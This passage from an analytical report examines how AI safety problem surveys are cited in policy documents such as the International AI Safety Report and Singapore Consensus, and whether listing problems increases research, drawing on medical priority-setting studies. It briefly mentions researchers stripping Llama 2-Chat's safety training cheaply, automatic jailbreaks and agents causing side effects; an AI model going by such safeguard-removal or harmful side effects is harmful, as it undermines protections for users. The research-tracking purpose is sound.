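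Lists by a single author may be easier for students to use than the dissertation-sized questions posed by Anwar and colleagues, which are too big for most courses. For example, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda wrote a series called *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* and promoted it in a talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*. He began the talk by asking how many people in the audience knew what the field was.

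BlueDot Impact lists the RLHF survey as an optional source of ideas in the opening unit of its project sprint (*Unit 1*). Students who finish BlueDot's current course can apply for the sprint, in which they work with an expert to produce something useful to the field (*Technical AI Safety*). In the last unit of the course, students choose a focus. The optional readings for that unit include research lists from UK AISI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and Open Philanthropy's guide for grant applicants, none of which is a problem survey (*Unit 6*).

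The survey seems better suited to this purpose than to an introductory lesson, because students at this stage know what RLHF is and need only one of the 23 challenges. They still have to turn that challenge into a small project, however. Another reading in the same unit, this one required, offers projects of about 30 hours on open-weight models (models that anyone can download).

Students can also start from a published result and try to improve on it. BlueDot's article on RLHF mentions researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat model for less than $200. A student on the alignment course later did the same in 30 minutes at no cost. The earlier study gave the student a model, a goal and a price to beat, none of which comes with a typical survey question.

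Some 2026 titles on BlueDot's blog suggest similar projects. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists a reproduction of a study by FAR.AI, a research organisation, on whether language models will try to persuade people on harmful topics. It also lists a post that checks and extends an existing test of sycophancy. These titles refer to earlier studies rather than surveys, but the writers could have found those studies, or the idea of working on sycophancy, through a survey.

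It's even harder to trace the source of a project in mentoring programmes such as MATS and SPAR, which some BlueDot alumni go on to join, because mentors often propose the projects. If a mentor who helped write a survey suggests one of its problems, the student's paper may cite the survey, but the student would probably have got the idea from the mentor without it. A student bringing a numbered question from a survey to a mentor who didn't help write it would be much better evidence of uptake. The best place to look for such cases would be the original project applications.

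## How do government and international reports use the surveys?

The two main international documents on AI safety both cite the surveys, but survey authors also held leading roles in producing both documents. Two American research agendas from 2025, written mostly by engineers, cover some of the same problems but draw on a different literature. Survey authors are easier to find in laws and official guidance than the surveys themselves.

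### The International AI Safety Report

Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in November 2023 asked for a shared scientific account of AI risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project. An interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024. In a foreword, the British government said it hoped the report would prompt research to close gaps in knowledge. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025. It was the work of 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026.

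Both editions summarise evidence and don't recommend specific policies, so neither can score above step 3 on the five-step scale, whatever it cites. A low score reflects the writers' mandate and doesn't show that they ignored the surveys.

The report could still make good use of a list of unsolved problems. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. A minister facing this choice needs to know which safeguards nobody can yet build. Noting that a problem is unsolved may therefore affect a government decision, even though it adds little to most research papers. Such a remark still counts as only a general mention on the scale.

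The 2025 edition lists the survey of large language models by Anwar and colleagues as reference 41. The references seem to be numbered in order of first appearance, so neighbouring entries probably support related points. References 40 and 42 are about how training a language model to predict text limits what it does well, and reference 43 is about how the frequency of terms in the training data affects a model's reasoning. The survey is therefore probably first cited to support a general point about the weaknesses of language models, which would be step 1.

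Bengio gives 5 December 2024 as the end of the writing period. The surveys on interpretability and multi-agent risks came out in the next two months, too late for that edition. All six surveys were available for the 2026 edition, but it has a narrower scope. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. It also adds a chapter on *societal resilience*, which means preparing society to withstand failures and misuse that are not prevented.

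These changes make it hard to compare the two editions by counting citations. If the second edition cited Anwar and colleagues less often, the writers might have thought less of the survey, or they might have cut the chapters where it was useful. A fair comparison would use only the topics that both editions cover, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

### How a conference draft became the Singapore Consensus

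The Singapore Consensus is both a problem survey and a policy product. Two of its five writing coordinators, Vanessa Wilfred and Wan Sie Lee, work for the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began as a consultation draft from an eight-person planning committee. The draft went to everyone attending a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it. After several rounds of changes, the final version came out on 8 May.

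The contributors included staff from the AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan, Korea and Singapore, a French counterpart, the EU AI Office and the OECD. They took part as individuals, and their views don't necessarily reflect their employers', so we can't treat the document as a commitment by any of those governments. Twelve days would also have been very little time for a government to approve it.

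Song and colleagues group the research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. They took this structure from the International AI Safety Report, their main source, and in each of the three chapters they name the corresponding part of that report. They also list 13 other frameworks as sources of research proposals, including the surveys by Hendrycks and colleagues, Anwar and colleagues, and Reuel and colleagues. They cite the other three surveys later, at particular points in the text.

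That makes ten uses of the six surveys.

| Survey | What the reference is for | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, Anwar and Reuel, each with colleagues (three uses) | Sources of research proposals for the whole document | 1 |
| Anwar and colleagues | Reasons why it is hard to filter a model's training data | 3 |
| Reuel and colleagues | Audits in which the auditor can't see the model's parameters and the developer can't see the tests | 3 |
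| Reuel and colleagues | The science of testing for dangerous capabilities is young | 1 |
| Casper and colleagues | One person's preferences change and can contradict each other | 3 |
| Hammond and colleagues | Failures among interacting agents call for theory, simulation and field tests | 3 |
| Hammond and colleagues | How idealised agents would reason about morals and games | 1 |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Interpretability might help to show that a system is safe | 1 |

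The scale probably rates the first row too low. These references don't support any particular problem, but they are more than a formality because they show where the proposals came from. The scale had the same flaw when applied to researchers who used surveys as starting points for a literature search. The document cites Hendrycks and colleagues only here, so nobody can tell which of the survey's twelve problems, if any, the drafters took from it.

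The four passages at step 3 are harder to classify because, in each one, Song and colleagues go on to propose research on the problem or describe what such research would involve. If that counts as a recommendation, all four passages reach step 4. But nearly every paragraph in the document proposes research, so any problem-specific citation in it would then count as uptake. The proposals also have no budget, deadline or responsible agency. Step 3 seems the better classification, since copying a problem from one list to another doesn't assign anyone to work on it.

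The reference for idealised agents is strange, because the survey by Hammond and colleagues is about harm from real AI systems that interact, while the sentence citing it is about the theory of how a perfectly rational agent would reason. The drafters may have had a different paper in mind, or remembered that the survey discusses game theory.

### Ideas without a reference

The Consensus does not include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* among its 148 references, although it uses the paper's vocabulary throughout. One paragraph has "reward hacking" and "unintended consequences" in its heading, and another is about scalable oversight. Song and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI post for reward hacking, and experiments and proposals on debate and similar methods for scalable oversight. Nine years after the 2016 list came out, obliteration by incorporation seems to have occurred, meaning that its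 terms are now so familiar that writers use them without citing it.

The RLHF survey may have had a similar influence on the next page. In the survey, Casper and colleagues argue that a single reward function can't represent a society whose members disagree, and they list this as a fundamental problem. Song and colleagues describe disagreement about how AI should behave as "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" and cite other work for ways to manage it. Casper was one of the writing coordinators, so he may have repeated a view he already held.

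Hendrycks's influence also comes through his textbook. Song and colleagues cite its chapter "Systemic safety" for the idea that safety depends on organisations as well as machines. Systemic safety is one of the four areas in the 2021 survey, but a count of references to the survey would miss this connection. The passage also cites the older engineering tradition of system safety, so the idea isn't purely his.

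Both editions of the Consensus highlight "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that rival companies or countries could share with little disadvantage to themselves. They compare this with Boeing and Airbus sharing information about aviation safety. They cite a 2025 paper for the idea, and three of its authors, Ben Bucknall, Anka Reuel and Robert Trager, also co-wrote the governance survey. The idea is probably more useful to a government deciding whether to cooperate with a rival than any of the survey's numbered questions.

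### What the 2026 edition changed

The conference met again on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July, added societal resilience as a fourth area because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough. It again drew on the International AI Safety Report and "complementary recent research prioritisation frameworks", but its account of the process no longer names the frameworks. The three surveys credited there in 2025 are therefore no longer credited there, though their proposals may still be in the text.

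The new edition also includes a guide for policymakers, which sorts the research by seven concerns:

- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical weapons;
- child safety and image-based abuse;
- mental health and consumer protection;
- AI agents in the economy;
- open-weight models;
- loss of control.

Each entry lists urgent research and the relevant section of the main report. An official responsible for consumer protection, for instance, can go straight to the research on sycophancy. None of the six surveys is organized by ministry responsibilities like this, although the governance survey includes a short policy brief.

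The guide also shows a risk in giving policymakers a list of unsolved problems, because a government that read only about those might pay for more research when it should be making companies use what already works. Bengio and colleagues judge the science comparatively mature for sexual images made without consent. They want better ways to stop people from removing safeguards, but they see standardisation and adoption as the main barrier for watermarks and other detection tools. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

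This judgement is also hard to reconcile with the governance survey, in which Reuel and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether watermarking could do what governments wanted. A labelling rule makes sense now if adoption is the main obstacle, but if watermarks are too easy to remove, the rule would mostly affect people who weren't trying to deceive anyone. In the 2025 edition, Song and colleagues took a middle position, arguing that watermarks are useful even though people can get round them, just as fingerprints are useful even though criminals can avoid leaving them. That seems right for investigating abuse, where catching some offenders is worthwhile, but it is less reassuring for voters who want to know whether a particular video is real.

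The clearest example of a document that uses the 2025 Consensus is its own successor, which updates its priorities and keeps most of its structure. Bengio and colleagues hope that the new edition will inform research funding. Its contributors again included staff from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU AI Office, and this time also from India's electronics and IT ministry. But an institute doesn't use a document just by sending someone to the conference that produced it. A national funding call that cited one of the numbered sections as the source of its topics would be better evidence.

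### The same people on both sides

Survey authors had leading roles in both editions of the report and both editions of the Consensus. Bengio co-wrote two of the six surveys, those on language models and technical governance. The table lists the survey authors who led or wrote each document, and some who helped in other ways.

| Document | Leading or writing roles | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Bengio (chair); Stephen Casper, Yejin Choi, Ben Garfinkel, Jessica Newman, Tobin South and Florian Tramèr (writing group) | Nitarshan Rajkumar (thanked for support or comments) |
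| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Bengio (chair); Ben Bucknall (chapter lead); Casper, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Newman (writing group) | Vincent Conitzer (senior adviser); Dan Hendrycks, Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan (informal reviewers) |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Bengio, Tegan Maharaj and Max Tegmark (planning committee); Casper and Tegmark (writing coordinators) | Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt and Robert Trager (contributors) |
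| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Bengio, Maharaj and Tegmark (steering committee); Casper (a lead writer) | Hendrycks, Chan, Bucknall and Lisa Soder (contributors) |

Six of the 28 people in the 2025 report's writing group had co-written a survey. Casper is the only person besides Bengio with a leading or writing role in all four documents, and he co-wrote four of the six surveys.

Seven of the ten uses in the 2025 Consensus are of surveys he co-wrote. He co-wrote four of the six surveys, so we would expect about 6.7 if the drafters had treated all six equally. This rough check shows no sign that the document favours his surveys over the other two, but it can't show whether a different team would have cited any of the surveys at all.

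Most of this overlap has an innocent explanation. Governments wanted experts on AI safety, and many of those experts had already helped to write a survey. Some critics of the surveys also contributed to the reports. Deborah Raji, who had examined the 2016 list against real accidents, was in the writing group for the 2025 report. Her co-author Roel Dobbe later criticised that report's approach to safety, and the 2026 edition lists him among its informal reviewers.

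The overlap still makes these citations poor evidence that a survey persuaded a government. A survey may have influenced who writes policy reports by helping its authors become known as people worth inviting, but counting citing passages cannot detect that influence.

Like the funders' calls, the four documents aren't independent of one another. The Consensus takes its structure from the report, and Sören Mindermann, the report's scientific lead in 2025, helped write both editions of the Consensus.

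### Two agendas from engineers

The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, developed a research agenda in a different way. Their report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) starts from the steps engineers take to make a physical system safe, identifies the points where machine learning doesn't fit, and states a "research gap" for each one.

Gap 2, for instance, is the lack of test data sets divided into scenarios, with an estimate of how much harm a failure would do in each. Risk is the harm multiplied by its probability, and a component should stay below an acceptable level of risk even when the mix of scenarios changes. Suppose a driving system fails equally often in fog and in sunshine, but a failure in fog does ten times as much harm. The system might be acceptable in a desert and too dangerous on a foggy coast, although its accuracy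 is the same in both places.

Gap 3 is about learning methods that keep working when conditions differ from the training data. This problem, robustness to distributional change, is one of the five on the 2016 list, but the National Academies cite a monograph on the mathematics of robust learning instead. Gap 8 is about *verification*, here meaning proof that a neural network has a desired property. Current methods work on small networks and small image collections but can't give meaningful guarantees for large language models. None of the surveys appear in the footnotes to the eight gaps from data collection to verification.

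The second agenda came from a one-day workshop at the University of Pennsylvania on 26 February 2025. It brought together grantees of the NSF's programme on safe learning-enabled systems and machine learning researchers. Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) write in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* that most of the grantees came from control theory, formal methods or work on systems that combine software and machinery. Four working groups discussed how to define safety, design for it, analyse it, and defend systems against attack.

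The first group couldn't settle on one definition of safety. A system might be safe because it stays within set limits, because it withstands attackers, or because the people around it understand what it will do. Participants agreed that context matters. If a robot spills water in a laboratory, someone mops it up, but the same spill in the home of a person who needs assistance could do real harm. The group treated the definition as a research problem, while most problem surveys offer one near the start and move on.

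The report's 16 references include none of the surveys. Survey authors, including Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini and Casper, wrote or co-wrote nine of the references. They influenced the report through their technical papers, as they did Open Philanthropy's guide for applicants. The reference closest to a problem survey is a 2024 framework for AI with guaranteed safety, which Bengio co-wrote.

The 2021 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues may have influenced the wording used by Alur and colleagues, who write that safety requires systems that are robust to unexpected situations, and people who monitor them for "anomalous or unsafe behavior". This closely follows the NSF's 2023 call for proposals, whose opening resembles the survey's abstract. The workshop's organisers almost certainly took the words from the NSF, so any influence from the survey would be indirect.

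The two agendas have more in common with each other than with the surveys. Both cite the same 2017 method for verifying neural networks and mention the same annual competition for verification tools. Some of the same engineers are also connected to both. Rajeev Alur organised the workshop, and the National Academies cite a paper he wrote with George Pappas and Insup Lee, who both attended.

Nobody on the workshop's list of participants had co-written any of the six surveys. This doesn't establish that official documents cite the surveys only when survey authors help to write them, because the workshop also differed in subject. Many participants worked on robots, aircraft and medical systems, for which a survey of language models or RLHF is of little use. A government report on language models written entirely by people who hadn't co-written any of the surveys would be a better test.

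### Laws and official guidance

References are a poor way to trace a survey's influence on a legal text. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out commitments and measures that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It isn't meant to review research, so it probably wouldn't cite a survey even if a drafter had taken an idea from one.

The drafters are easier to trace. Independent experts led the working groups that prepared the Code. Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against the most serious risks, and Anka Reuel, first author of the governance survey, was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal risk management. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists Lisa Soder, another author of that survey, as a contributor from the EU AI Office, which oversees the Code. All three must have known the survey's questions well,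 but that doesn't show that the questions shaped any of the Code's rules.

A match between specific items would be stronger evidence. Casper and colleagues, for example, list details of RLHF training that companies could disclose to auditors. If a regulator required nearly the same details in nearly the same order, the survey would be a likely source even if the regulator didn't cite it. A general requirement to document training would be much weaker evidence, because regulators require documentation in many industries.

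Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has in turn helped to shape a list of research problems. Song and colleagues name 13 sources for their list, including three of the surveys and NIST's January 2025 guidelines on the misuse of powerful AI models. Alur and colleagues list NIST's AI Risk Management Framework among existing efforts to define safety, along with standards for cars and aircraft. The first version of that framework dates from January 2023, when only the survey by Hendrycks and colleagues had appeared, so the other five surveys cannot have influenced it.

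### How databases count policy citations

Overton, a commercial database, collects documents from governments, international bodies and think tanks. Its software extracts the references in them and matches these to research papers, so it can count how many policy documents cite a given paper. These counts are useful to universities that want to show their research has an effect outside academia.

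Policy documents rarely cite research papers. In 2016, Lutz Bornmann and two co-authors used data from a similar service to study about 191,000 papers on climate change, and found that 1.2% were mentioned in a policy document. By that standard, a survey with even one policy citation looks unusual. But scientists wrote the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus much like academic reviews, with long lists of references, so a citation in either is easier to get than one in a typical ministry paper.

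Counts of policy documents have the same weakness as counts of papers. The 2025 Consensus would add one to the total for each of the six surveys and nothing for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The survey by Hendrycks and colleagues appears only in the list of sources, but it would count as much as the survey by Hammond and colleagues, whose problem gets its own paragraph.

Errors in reference lists can also make citation counts unreliable. The list in the 2025 Consensus has 148 entries, but five works appear more than once, and the International AI Safety Report appears three times, so software that counted entries would overcount citations of that report. Errors can also hide a citation. Song and colleagues cite "Li-B" and "Barez" for methods that remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but both labels lead to the same benchmark paper by Li and co-authors. They may have meant to cite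 *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, a 2025 paper led by Fazl Barez, who contributed to the Consensus. If so, a database would miss a citation of another list of open problems.

The 2026 edition has a similar problem with dates and names. Bengio and colleagues repeatedly date the paper on areas of mutual interest to 2005 instead of 2025. They also cite "Reuel et al., 2024" for the need to improve the quality and documentation of benchmarks. That could be the governance survey, but another 2024 paper led by Reuel, on the quality of AI benchmarks, fits the sentence better. A search by author and year would probably count this passage as a citation of the survey by mistake.

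Even if a database matches every citation correctly, its results depend on which documents it treats as policy. The Singapore Consensus is on a preprint server, where most documents are research papers, so a database might leave it out, file it as research, or count it as policy because a government agency helped produce it. For a handful of documents like these, reading the citing passages is quicker and safer.

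## Do listed problems get more work because they were listed?

Listing a problem probably doesn't lead to much more work on it, judging by medicine, where researchers have compared topics on a priority list with topics left off it. AI safety seems to have no such comparison yet. The available evidence consists of histories of single problems and a few counts of papers by topic. Neither can isolate the *listing effect*, the extra work a problem receives because a survey listed it.

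### Side effects, from vases to the Game of Life

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* attributes side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, to a wrong objective function. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* points out that a complex environment has too many kinds of possible side effects for anyone to write a penalty for each one. Researchers therefore looked for a general way to make a system careful, and for environments to test it in.

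AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 suite of small simulated worlds, included an early test for side effects in which an agent has to get from one place to another without doing anything irreversible.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test to address a perceived shortage of environments for measuring progress on safety problems. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent walks around this grid and stops the eight cells next to it from coming to life or dying, so it can disrupt a pattern just by walking past, and the damage may spread in ways that are hard to predict. A SafeLife level has many side effects to avoid, rather than the single, immediate one in a gridworld level.

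*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used SafeLife to test a method called attainable utility preservation. The method gives the agent a second, unrelated goal and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue it. For action *a* in state *s*, the agent receives

ordinary reward − λ × |Q(*s*, *a*) − Q(*s*, do nothing)|

where Q is the agent's expected success at the second goal and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An agent that wrecks its surroundings usually changes what it could do later, so it pays for the damage even though nobody listed the vases. Earlier versions used many randomly generated goals, and learning all of them in SafeLife would have taken far too much experience. With only one, the agent still completed its task at a modest cost and avoided many side effects.

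*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead rewards the agent for remaining able to do other tasks later. This can give the agent a reason to interfere with people. For example, if it might be asked to serve a meal tomorrow, it has a reason to stop people from eating the meal today. The paper's method therefore ignores future tasks that would have become impossible even if the agent had done nothing. In gridworld tests, it avoided this interference and prevented side effects better than a simple penalty for irreversible actions.

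None of the six people who wrote the 2016 list wrote any of these papers. But the researchers knew one another, and they could have picked up the problem in conversation. The paper on future tasks thanks Alexander Turner, who worked on the SafeLife experiment, and Carroll Wainwright, who helped build SafeLife. The worry is also much older than the list, which gave it a convenient name. The future tasks paper cites both the list and a classic 1969 text on the *frame problem*, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged.

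Counting papers would overstate the follow-up work, because the SafeLife chapter of Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the 2020 study almost word for word.

By 2026, at least one large classification of the field no longer had a category for side effects. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) sorted safety papers from ten conferences into 19 other subjects, adapted from research agendas published in 2025. This doesn't mean the problem was solved. An AI agent that deletes someone's files while tidying up a computer has a side-effects problem, but a paper about it might now be classed as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training.

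### Attacks on chat models, and agents that interact

Adversarial robustness, one of the twelve problems in the 2021 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, has attracted far more papers. For 2020 to 2025, Silva counted 127 papers on the robustness of language models and agents and another 422 on red-teaming. Four people wrote the survey, so they can't have written most of these 549 papers. One of the four, Nicholas Carlini, was known for attacks on neural networks before 2021, and in 2023 he helped develop an automatic method for jailbreaking chat models. He would very likely have done that work without the survey.

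The timing also suggests that red-teaming grew for a reason other than being listed. The total number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, and Silva links the growth in red-teaming to the spread of chat models. Once millions of people were using chatbots, researchers didn't need a survey to know that jailbreaks were a problem.

The survey of multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues is too recent to have much of a history. Silva found only 19 papers mainly about multi-agent safety in six years of conferences, and many 2025 papers were submitted before the survey came out that February or within a few months afterward. Papers funded through the 2026 multi-agent call will count as an effect of the listing only if the funders would not have offered the money without the survey. Even if a grantee answered one of the survey's questions, we wouldn't know what the grantee would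 have done without it.

### Other reasons for a listed problem to grow

Survey authors notice problems that people are already working on, such as interpretability. Based on the shares Silva reports, about 19 papers on understanding models appeared in 2020, about 340 from 2021 through 2024, and about 417 in 2025. Counting only the papers that followed the January 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues would miss that the rise began well before it.

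Authors may also list work that they intend to do themselves. Paediatric Emergency Research UK and Ireland, a network of doctors and researchers, published its first list of priorities in 2015. According to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, studies across several hospitals have since addressed most of them. Listing may not have caused those studies, because the list was the network's own agenda and its members may have voted for topics they already wanted to study. The list could still have helped them agree on which study to run first, which is more useful to a network that needs many hospitals for each study than to a lone researcher.

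Outside events can also outweigh the effect of any list. *Research intensity for neglected tropical diseases and other infectious diseases* describes how COVID-19 led many researchers to suspend their existing work. A list of infectious-disease priorities from late 2019 would have looked prescient or useless by 2021, depending on whether it happened to mention coronaviruses. The release of a much more capable AI model can have a similar but smaller effect.

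### A comparison with unlisted problems

To separate these causes, a researcher could compare listed problems with similar unlisted ones, before and after the survey. It would work like this:

1. Write down the listed problems in terms precise enough to sort papers by.
2. Pair each with an unlisted problem that had about as many papers, and was growing about as fast, before the survey came out. Whoever chooses the pairs shouldn't know the later counts.
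3. Count the papers on both for several years on either side of publication.
4. Subtract the growth of the unlisted problems from that of the listed ones, with and without papers by the survey's authors.

*Quantifying the Lack of Scientific Interest in Neglected Tropical Diseases* paired 13 neglected diseases with 13 other conditions that cause the loss of about as many years of healthy life, and found fewer papers since 1970 on the neglected diseases. A similar comparison could test whether listing a problem leads to more work on it, but each listed problem would have to be paired with an unlisted one that had received about as much earlier research, instead of being matched on burden.

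It may be hard to find unlisted problems comparable to those in the survey by Anwar and colleagues, because its 200 questions leave out few important problems with language models. The best candidates would be problems that Anwar and colleagues considered but dropped at the last moment.

Suppose the listed problems go from 40 papers a year to 100, and the unlisted problems paired with them go from 40 to 90. In a simple before-and-after count, all 60 extra papers would seem to come from the survey. But the unlisted problems gained 50 without being listed, so the listed ones would probably have gained about 50 anyway. If the assumptions behind the comparison hold, at most 10 of the 60 extra papers are due to listing. The table shows what can go wrong with this comparison.

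| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on the estimate of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups would have grown equally without the survey | New models made the listed problems more urgent | Too high |
| The survey's authors hadn't already planned the extra work | They write 8 of the 100 papers, all planned beforehand | Only 2 remain |
| Authors don't relabel their work | Five papers on other topics adopt the list's vocabulary | Only 5 remain |
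| The survey doesn't take work from unlisted problems | Five papers move from the unlisted group to the listed one | The listed problems gain 5 and the field gains none |
| The survey doesn't bring work to unlisted problems | It attracts newcomers who write five papers on them | Too low, since the true effect on listed problems is 15 |

The true figure could be higher than "at most 10", because a survey that brings people into the field could help problems it never mentions (last row).

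The number of papers each group starts with also matters. If the unlisted problems had grown from 80 papers to 180, they would have gained 100 papers, compared with 60 for the listed ones, but the listed problems would still have grown faster in percentage terms, by 150% compared with 125%. The researcher has to choose between absolute and percentage growth before seeing the result.

Chance also makes the estimate uncertain. If each count varies randomly by about its square root, as is usually assumed for independent events, the standard error of the estimate is √(40 + 100 + 40 + 90), or about 16. A 95% interval would then run from about −22 to 42, so a result of 10 would be compatible with a harmful survey or a very useful one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 10, the researcher would need about 21 pairs of groups this size. Longer periods would also help, but many other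 things change over ten years.

### What the conference data can test

The obvious place to start is Silva's collection of 69,290 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025, gathered for a study of how safety research treats anti-Black racism. One language model screened every title and abstract for possible safety and ethics papers, and a second coded those in detail. The study identified 2,182 safety papers. Its categories match some parts of the surveys better than others.

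| Listed problem | Closest category | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects, reward hacking and safe exploration (2016) | None | None |
| Scalable oversight (2016, 2023 and 2024) | Scalable oversight, 113 papers | Close |
| Adversarial robustness (2021) | Adversarial robustness, 127 papers; red-teaming, 422 | Partial, since most work on image models counts as reliability research |
| Individual problems in interpretability (2025) | Interpretability, 761 papers | Too broad |
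| Risks from interacting agents (2025) | Multi-agent safety, 19 papers | Close, but very few papers |

Scalable oversight is the best match but a poor test, because it has been listed since 2016 and the data include no period before it was listed. The 2021 survey is not a much better test, because the data include only one full year before it, with just 34 safety papers. Silva gives yearly figures only for seven broad groups, so the published tables can't show when work on a particular subject grew.

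Shares can mislead as well. Silva writes that *agent foundations*, the most theoretical group, "almost disappeared" when it fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%. Over the same period, its number of papers rose slightly, from 6 out of 34 to about 8 out of 1,282. If a test used agent foundations as the unlisted problem in a pair, it would show a collapse if it measured shares and a slight rise if it counted papers.

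The collection leaves out preprints, workshop papers and the tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where someone might now publish a test environment like SafeLife. It includes only two papers mainly on AI control, a topic Open Philanthropy had starred in its guide for applicants, and one on biological risk. There is surely more work on both topics.

The definition of safety matters even more. Silva compared the new classification with Roytburg and Miller's, which uses a broader definition that follows the agenda of the 2021 survey. Silva matched 1,882 papers that they had called safety research. The new system classed only 27% of these as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. Whether a survey on robustness seems to have a large effect or hardly any might therefore depend on which definition is used.

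Silva plans to release the data once the paper is accepted. Someone could then re-sort the abstracts into the problems the surveys list and a matched set of unlisted problems. They would still need papers from before 2020 to test the older lists.

### Iran's national priorities

Medical researchers have made this kind of comparison. In 2008, Iran's Ministry of Health and 40 medical universities set research priorities for 2009 to 2013. In *Iran's research prioritization*, Fakhri, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) checked whether researchers had followed them. They classified 5,049 clinical trials from the national registry by whether each matched one of ten priorities for communicable diseases, one of ten for other conditions, or neither. Then they compared trials that began in the five years before 2009 with those that began from 2009 to 2013.

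| Type of disease | Topics | Trials, 2004–2008 | Trials, 2009–2013 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-communicable | Listed | 211 | 1,322 | 6.3 times |
| Non-communicable | Unlisted | 437 | 2,702 | 6.2 times |
| Communicable | Listed | 40 | 137 | 3.4 times |
| Communicable | Unlisted | 24 | 106 | 4.4 times |

If trials on the listed non-communicable diseases had grown at the same rate as trials on the unlisted ones, there would have been about 1,305 in the second period. There were 1,322, so the most we could credit to the list is about 17 trials in five years. The listed communicable diseases had 137 trials, fewer than the roughly 177 they would have had at the growth rate of the unlisted ones.

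The comparison has weaknesses. The registry opened in 2008 and must have missed many earlier trials, which probably explains part of the sixfold growth. This doesn't bias the comparison if the registry missed listed and unlisted trials equally often. The ministry published the final list in 2010, after the five-year period had begun. The unlisted group included all other diseases, rather than ones chosen to resemble the listed diseases.

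The Iranian figures also show how easily a single case can mislead. Trials on antimicrobial resistance rose from 2 to 32 after it became a priority, and trials on hospital infections rose from 6 to 56, but trials on leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease that was also on the list, fell from 12 to 7. The first two cases alone would strongly suggest that listing a problem leads to more work on it.

Fakhri and colleagues blame both the lack of a plan to turn priorities into studies and the use of priorities that name whole subjects instead of specific questions. They contrast this with COVID-19, which appears in the titles of 739 trials registered by August 2023, and credit policymakers with saying clearly what research they needed. The pandemic itself seems a simpler explanation for the number of trials.

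### What happens to a Top 10 from patients

The James Lind Alliance, a British programme founded in 2003, brings patients, carers and health professionals together to agree on the ten most important research questions about a condition. In *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 people who between them knew 25 of these partnerships. Researchers mostly used a Top 10 to strengthen the case for studies they had already planned. Nobody reported changing their plans to take up a priority, or dropping a topic because it wasn't on the list.

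Only three of the interviewees were researchers who had worked with a list they hadn't helped to write, so we can't conclude that it never happens. Some said the list had encouraged them to persist with a grant application, and a study that would otherwise have been abandoned counts as an effect of listing. Staley and colleagues also heard worries that applicants might present a favourite idea as fitting a broad priority (relabelling, in the table above).

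Lists seemed to do more when a funder took them up. After a partnership of parents and clinicians chose the management of continence problems in disabled children as a priority, the UK's National Institute for Health Research put out a call for a survey of current practice in the health service. Parents who helped prepare a proposal noticed that the survey would miss what families did at home, so they added this to the proposal. It won the funding, and two of the parents became co-investigators. Another funder didn't consult the partnership and wrote its call so badly that nobody could devise a proposal to fit it. In Lyme disease, where doctors disagree about the chronic form, no British study had addressed the priorities seven years after they were set.

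In *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, Tatum found that 17% of the 525 Alliance priorities examined had led to funded research. Priorities were more likely to get funding if they ranked near the top of a list, or if they named all four parts of a clinical question: the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. These are only associations. The study didn't compare listed questions with unlisted ones, so easily fundable questions might have been funded without being listed.

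Broad priorities are a problem because almost any study seems to address them. Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, matched 452 studies, worth about £113 million, with 23 priorities, and every study fitted at least one. Studies worth £94 million fitted the first priority, which was to find effective and kinder treatments. Five priorities received no funding, including making hospital stays better, which children had put first. The count also began in January 2020, when the partnership was only starting to collect topics, so some of the matched grants are older than the list.

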